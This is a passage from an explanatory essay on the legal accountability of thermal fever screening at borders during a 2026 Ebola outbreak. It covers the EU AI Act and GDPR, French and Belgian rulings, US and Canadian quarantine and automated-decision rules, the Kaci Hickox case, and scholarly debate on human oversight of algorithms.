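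High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to trace an Ebola case, since incubation takes at most 21 days. But the Act leaves the content of the log fairly open. It requires details such as who verified the result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A fever camera's log could satisfy the Act and still omit the ear reading and the officer's decision, the facts an investigator would need most.

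A public authority also has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who will be affected, how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and where to complain. The authority sends the result to the regulator. It must register the system too, but border systems go into a closed section of the EU database, so travellers and journalists can't look them up.

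Article 86 gives travellers the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in an official decision that significantly harms them. A useful explanation would include the threshold, the second reading and how often such alerts are wrong, not just the camera's first reading.

### When a reading becomes personal data

Data-protection law already applies, whether or not the camera counts as AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that nobody may process unless an exception applies. Two exceptions matter at borders. The first is explicit consent, which must be freely given and is therefore hard to obtain from someone who will miss a flight if they refuse. The second is public interest, including protection against serious health threats from abroad, but this requires a law with specific safeguards.

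In June 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, considered whether these rules apply to temperature readings that nobody saves. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a civil liberties group, had challenged two uses of thermal cameras in Lisses, a town near Paris. The judge allowed the first, a fixed camera at a municipal building that staff and visitors could use to check themselves if they wished. It stored nothing, and no official operated it or acted on the result.

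In the town's schools, by contrast, municipal staff pointed portable cameras at children and teachers, and anyone with a high reading had to leave. The judge treated this as automated processing of health data, although the cameras kept no recording. The town had to stop because no law authorised the checks, it did not have valid consent and it had not done an impact assessment. The ruling has limited authority because it was made urgently, without a full trial.

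A border camera resembles the one in the schools in that an officer watches the screen, knows which traveller set it off and acts on the result. A plain hand-held thermometer may be different. During the pandemic, CNIL, the French regulator, took the view that data-protection law did not cover manual readings that were not recorded. Two travellers with the same temperature could therefore have different rights, depending on which device was used.

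In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted "processing" broadly in a Czech case about COVID-19 certificates, holding that scanning a certificate with an official app to check its validity is processing of personal data. So deleting a reading immediately makes a system less intrusive, but data protection law still applies.

### The Belgian airport fines

The Belgian data-protection authority applied these rules to airports in two decisions of April 2022. From June 2020, Brussels Airport at Zaventem and Brussels South Charleroi Airport had used thermal cameras to identify passengers with a temperature above 38 °C. At Zaventem, staff of a contractor, Ambuce Rescue Team, then questioned those passengers about COVID-19 symptoms. The authority fined Brussels Airport €200,000, Charleroi €100,000 and the contractor €20,000.

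The airports had relied largely on an official protocol for air travel during the pandemic. The authority decided that the protocol was not the clear and precise law the GDPR requires, so the airports had no valid basis for processing health data. It also criticised their impact assessments and the information they had given passengers.

These fines may not be final. Brussels Airport went to the Market Court, the section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that hears challenges to the authority's decisions, and the court appears to have annulled the Zaventem decision in December 2022. The outcome for Charleroi is less certain, and anyone relying on either fine should check the judgments first.

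The airports deserve some sympathy. In the spring of 2020 a government protocol suggested temperature checks, and a company that ignored it would have risked blame for spreading the virus. If the protocol was too weak a legal basis, the fault lay at least partly with the state that issued it, yet the state was not fined. A government can avoid this problem before the next outbreak by passing a short law that sets out who may take travellers' temperatures, what threshold applies, and when the data must be deleted.

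### Decisions made by software alone

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The separate exception for public health is not enough.

This rule would cover a gate that, without any staff involved, refused passengers with a high reading. It normally would not cover a camera that sends people to a nurse, because the nurse decides and a two-minute recheck is hardly a significant effect.

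Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A court could reason the same way about an airline that refused to board everyone a camera flagged. The number of alerts that staff override would be good evidence of whether their involvement is real, but few checkpoints record it.

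### Quarantine powers in the United States

In the United States, the Public Health Service Act of 1944 allows federal health officials to make rules to prevent the introduction of disease from abroad. CDC's regulations permit non-invasive checks at ports of entry, expressly including thermal imaging and non-contact thermometers. CDC can also detain an arriving traveller whom it reasonably believes to be infected with a disease on a list set by the president, which includes Ebola.

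The same act lets the government suspend entry from places with a dangerous disease. This power, widely known as Title 42, is the basis for the 2026 entry bans, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says She Returned From Uganda as Ebola Measures Were Announced*.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides whether to admit someone, and CDC decides whether to isolate them. The law obliges customs officers to help enforce quarantine rules, and a US government alert carried by allAfrica describes the Ebola screening as a joint task. In practice, border officers mostly choose which travelers CDC assesses, because CDC can assess only the people it knows about.

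The journalist Laura Kelly described a failure at the first step, when an officer refers travellers for screening. She landed at Dulles from Uganda on 24 May and used Global Entry, a fast lane for approved travellers. By her account, the officer mentioned Uganda to the passenger ahead of her and sent that passenger for screening, but asked her only whether she had anything to declare, then wished her a nice day. According to IBTimes UK, which relayed her report from The Hill, CDC did not address her case. If her account is right, the lapse came before any temperature check, so CDC's records would contain no failed check.

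When CDC detains a traveller, it must issue a written order that states the facts and its legal authority, and must reassess the order within 72 hours. The traveller can then ask for a medical review, with a lawyer or other representative, and CDC must provide representatives for people who can't afford them. The reviewer may work for CDC but can't be the official who signed the order. A detained person can also ask a federal court for release through habeas corpus, the traditional challenge to unlawful detention.

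Airlines must enforce the travel declaration that began in November. CDC's *Requirement for Attestation by All Persons Traveling by Air* (2026) accepts a ticked electronic box as a signature, and an amendment of 28 October clarified that crew must also complete the declaration. Travellers are responsible for its truth under a general law against false statements to the government. An airline that has collected every form has met its duty, even if some are false.

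### Canada's rules on automated decisions

Under Canada's Quarantine Act, border officers serve as screening officers and refer travellers to quarantine officers, who have medical training or other health qualifications. Staff may use any screening technology that the health minister has authorised, provided it doesn't enter the body.

A separate government policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, covers software that makes or supports official decisions about people. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, and the department's duties increase with the level. Software may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. At every level, the department must publish the assessment, test the system and tell people how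 to challenge a result.

ArriveCAN received a level 2 rating partly because officers were expected to review doubtful records, but the directive didn't require human review at that level.

The directive binds departments as internal policy, and a traveller can't sue just because a department ignored it. Anyone harmed by a federal decision can ask the Federal Court to review it. Travellers can also complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and publish findings under the Privacy Act. The Commissioner can't order a department to comply, which is why the border agency could at first decline to correct the ArriveCAN records.

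### A healthy traveller detained

Suppose a false alert leads officials to send a healthy traveller to hospital overnight, and the traveller misses a flight and loses a day's pay. Whether anyone has broken the law depends more on whether the officials had reasonable grounds at the time than on the mistake itself.

Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, landed at Newark in October 2014 after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. Officials had held her for several hours when a forehead scanner showed a fever of 101 °F (38.3 °C). An oral thermometer at the hospital gave a normal reading, and she tested negative for Ebola. But New Jersey kept her in an isolation tent for about 80 hours in total, and she sued.

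In 2016, a federal judge dismissed her constitutional claims, mainly because the law protects officials who have not violated a clearly established right, but he let a state-law claim for false imprisonment continue. In a 2017 settlement, New Jersey paid no damages but agreed to new quarantine rules that included access to a lawyer and a hearing.

If federal officials had detained her, she would have had even less chance of compensation, because the statute that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims for damages caused by a federal quarantine. American law therefore gives people effective ways to end a detention but little chance of being compensated for it.

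European human rights law is more generous to people who are detained. The European Convention on Human Rights permits detention to prevent the spread of infectious disease, but the European Court of Human Rights held in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) that it must be a last resort, after the authorities have considered milder measures. Anyone detained in breach of the Convention has a right to compensation. An authority that skipped an easy second reading would struggle to show that it had considered milder measures.

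It is hard for a traveller to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed flight. The manufacturer can also argue that the airport ignored the instructions by putting the camera in a draughty hall. Under the GDPR, the traveller can claim compensation from the operator if it mishandled their data, but has to prove actual harm as well as a breach.

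### An infected traveller released

An infected traveller who gets through screening may harm people who never went near the checkpoint. Kenya reported nine cases linked to an imported infection by mid-November, two of them fatal, according to the Nigerian Tribune. Uganda's health ministry said paracetamol had lowered the imported patient's temperature at Entebbe. If so, the camera measured the temperature correctly, the staff followed its result, and it is hard to name anyone at the checkpoint who broke a duty.

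Other releases are easier to blame on someone. An officer may have ignored an alert, or a border agency may never have sent the traveller to be checked, as Kelly said happened to her. Investigators need records from several organisations to tell these cases apart.

| Who | What an investigator would need from them | Healthy traveller detained | Infected traveller released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Accuracy tests, any correction to readings, instructions | Liable mainly for injury or damage, seldom for delay | Liable only if a defect caused the infection |
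| Airport or other operator | Camera settings, calibration, alerts | Complaint to a data-protection regulator; compensation for proven harm | Depends on national negligence law |
| Officer or nurse | Second reading, decision and reason | Often protected from personal liability | Discipline is more likely than a lawsuit |
| State | Legal basis, threshold, staffing, written orders | Court review and release; compensation in some countries | Inquiry; lawsuits face strong defences |

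In the United States, a rule would bar a family from suing over a missed case if their claim concerned policy choices, such as how to design a screening programme or how many nurses to hire. The rule might not apply if an officer disobeyed a specific written instruction. Clear instructions therefore protect officers who follow them but expose the government to claims when someone doesn't, which may make some agencies reluctant to write them.

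The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. After a missed case, the duty roster shows which screener was working, but it may not be easy to find out who raised the alert threshold to shorten the queue.

States rarely hold each other accountable. Kenya could raise a complaint against Uganda under the International Health Regulations, which provide for negotiation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration. The regulations have no scheme for compensating the patients' families.

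### Does an officer make a flawed system acceptable?

Many of these laws, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Canadian directive, treat a system as less dangerous if a person can overrule it. Ben Green (2022), who works on algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticizes that idea in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a study of 41 such policies.

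He argues that people can't do what the policies require of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and often make the results worse when they overrule it. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable. This allows the agency to adopt the system and the vendor to sell it, and when it fails, both can blame the officer for not noticing the fault.

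Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments described earlier give the first step some support, since labels shifted people's judgements of faces and biased advice changed whom professionals chose. But fever screening is a hard case for Green, because human oversight works as it should there. A nurse can check the camera's reading with an ear thermometer, and in the worked example an independent second reading raised the share of correct referrals from under 2% to 63%. Green could answer that the improvement comes from the thermometer, and that a rule requiring a second measurement is better than one requiring "oversight".

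His second step fits the border evidence better. Officers who review alerts cannot correct a camera's failure to give one. A government that responds to doubts about cameras by saying trained staff review every alert has addressed false alarms but not missed infections. ArriveCAN's impact level is an example from document checks.

Other scholars defend keeping a person involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in such systems play several roles, including treating those affected with dignity and being someone they can hold responsible. A frightened traveller in an isolation room needs someone to explain what is happening, whether or not that person improves the detection rate. Crootof and her colleagues also warn that lawmakers seldom say which role they have in mind, and that a person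 hired for one role may be bad at another.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, wants to repair human oversight rather than reduce its role. He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, so he proposes checks on them as well. At a port, an outside inspector could compare the camera's log with the second readings, much as the UK's chief inspector timed officers at the passport gates.

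Green's plan would be too slow to start during an emergency, but governments could carry it out beforehand. WHO declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May, and Americans were landing at Dulles for screening within a week. No legislature could have reviewed evidence on thermometers in that time. But governments have brought back the same cameras with each outbreak since 2003, so they have had years between emergencies to test them, publish the results and approve a plan.
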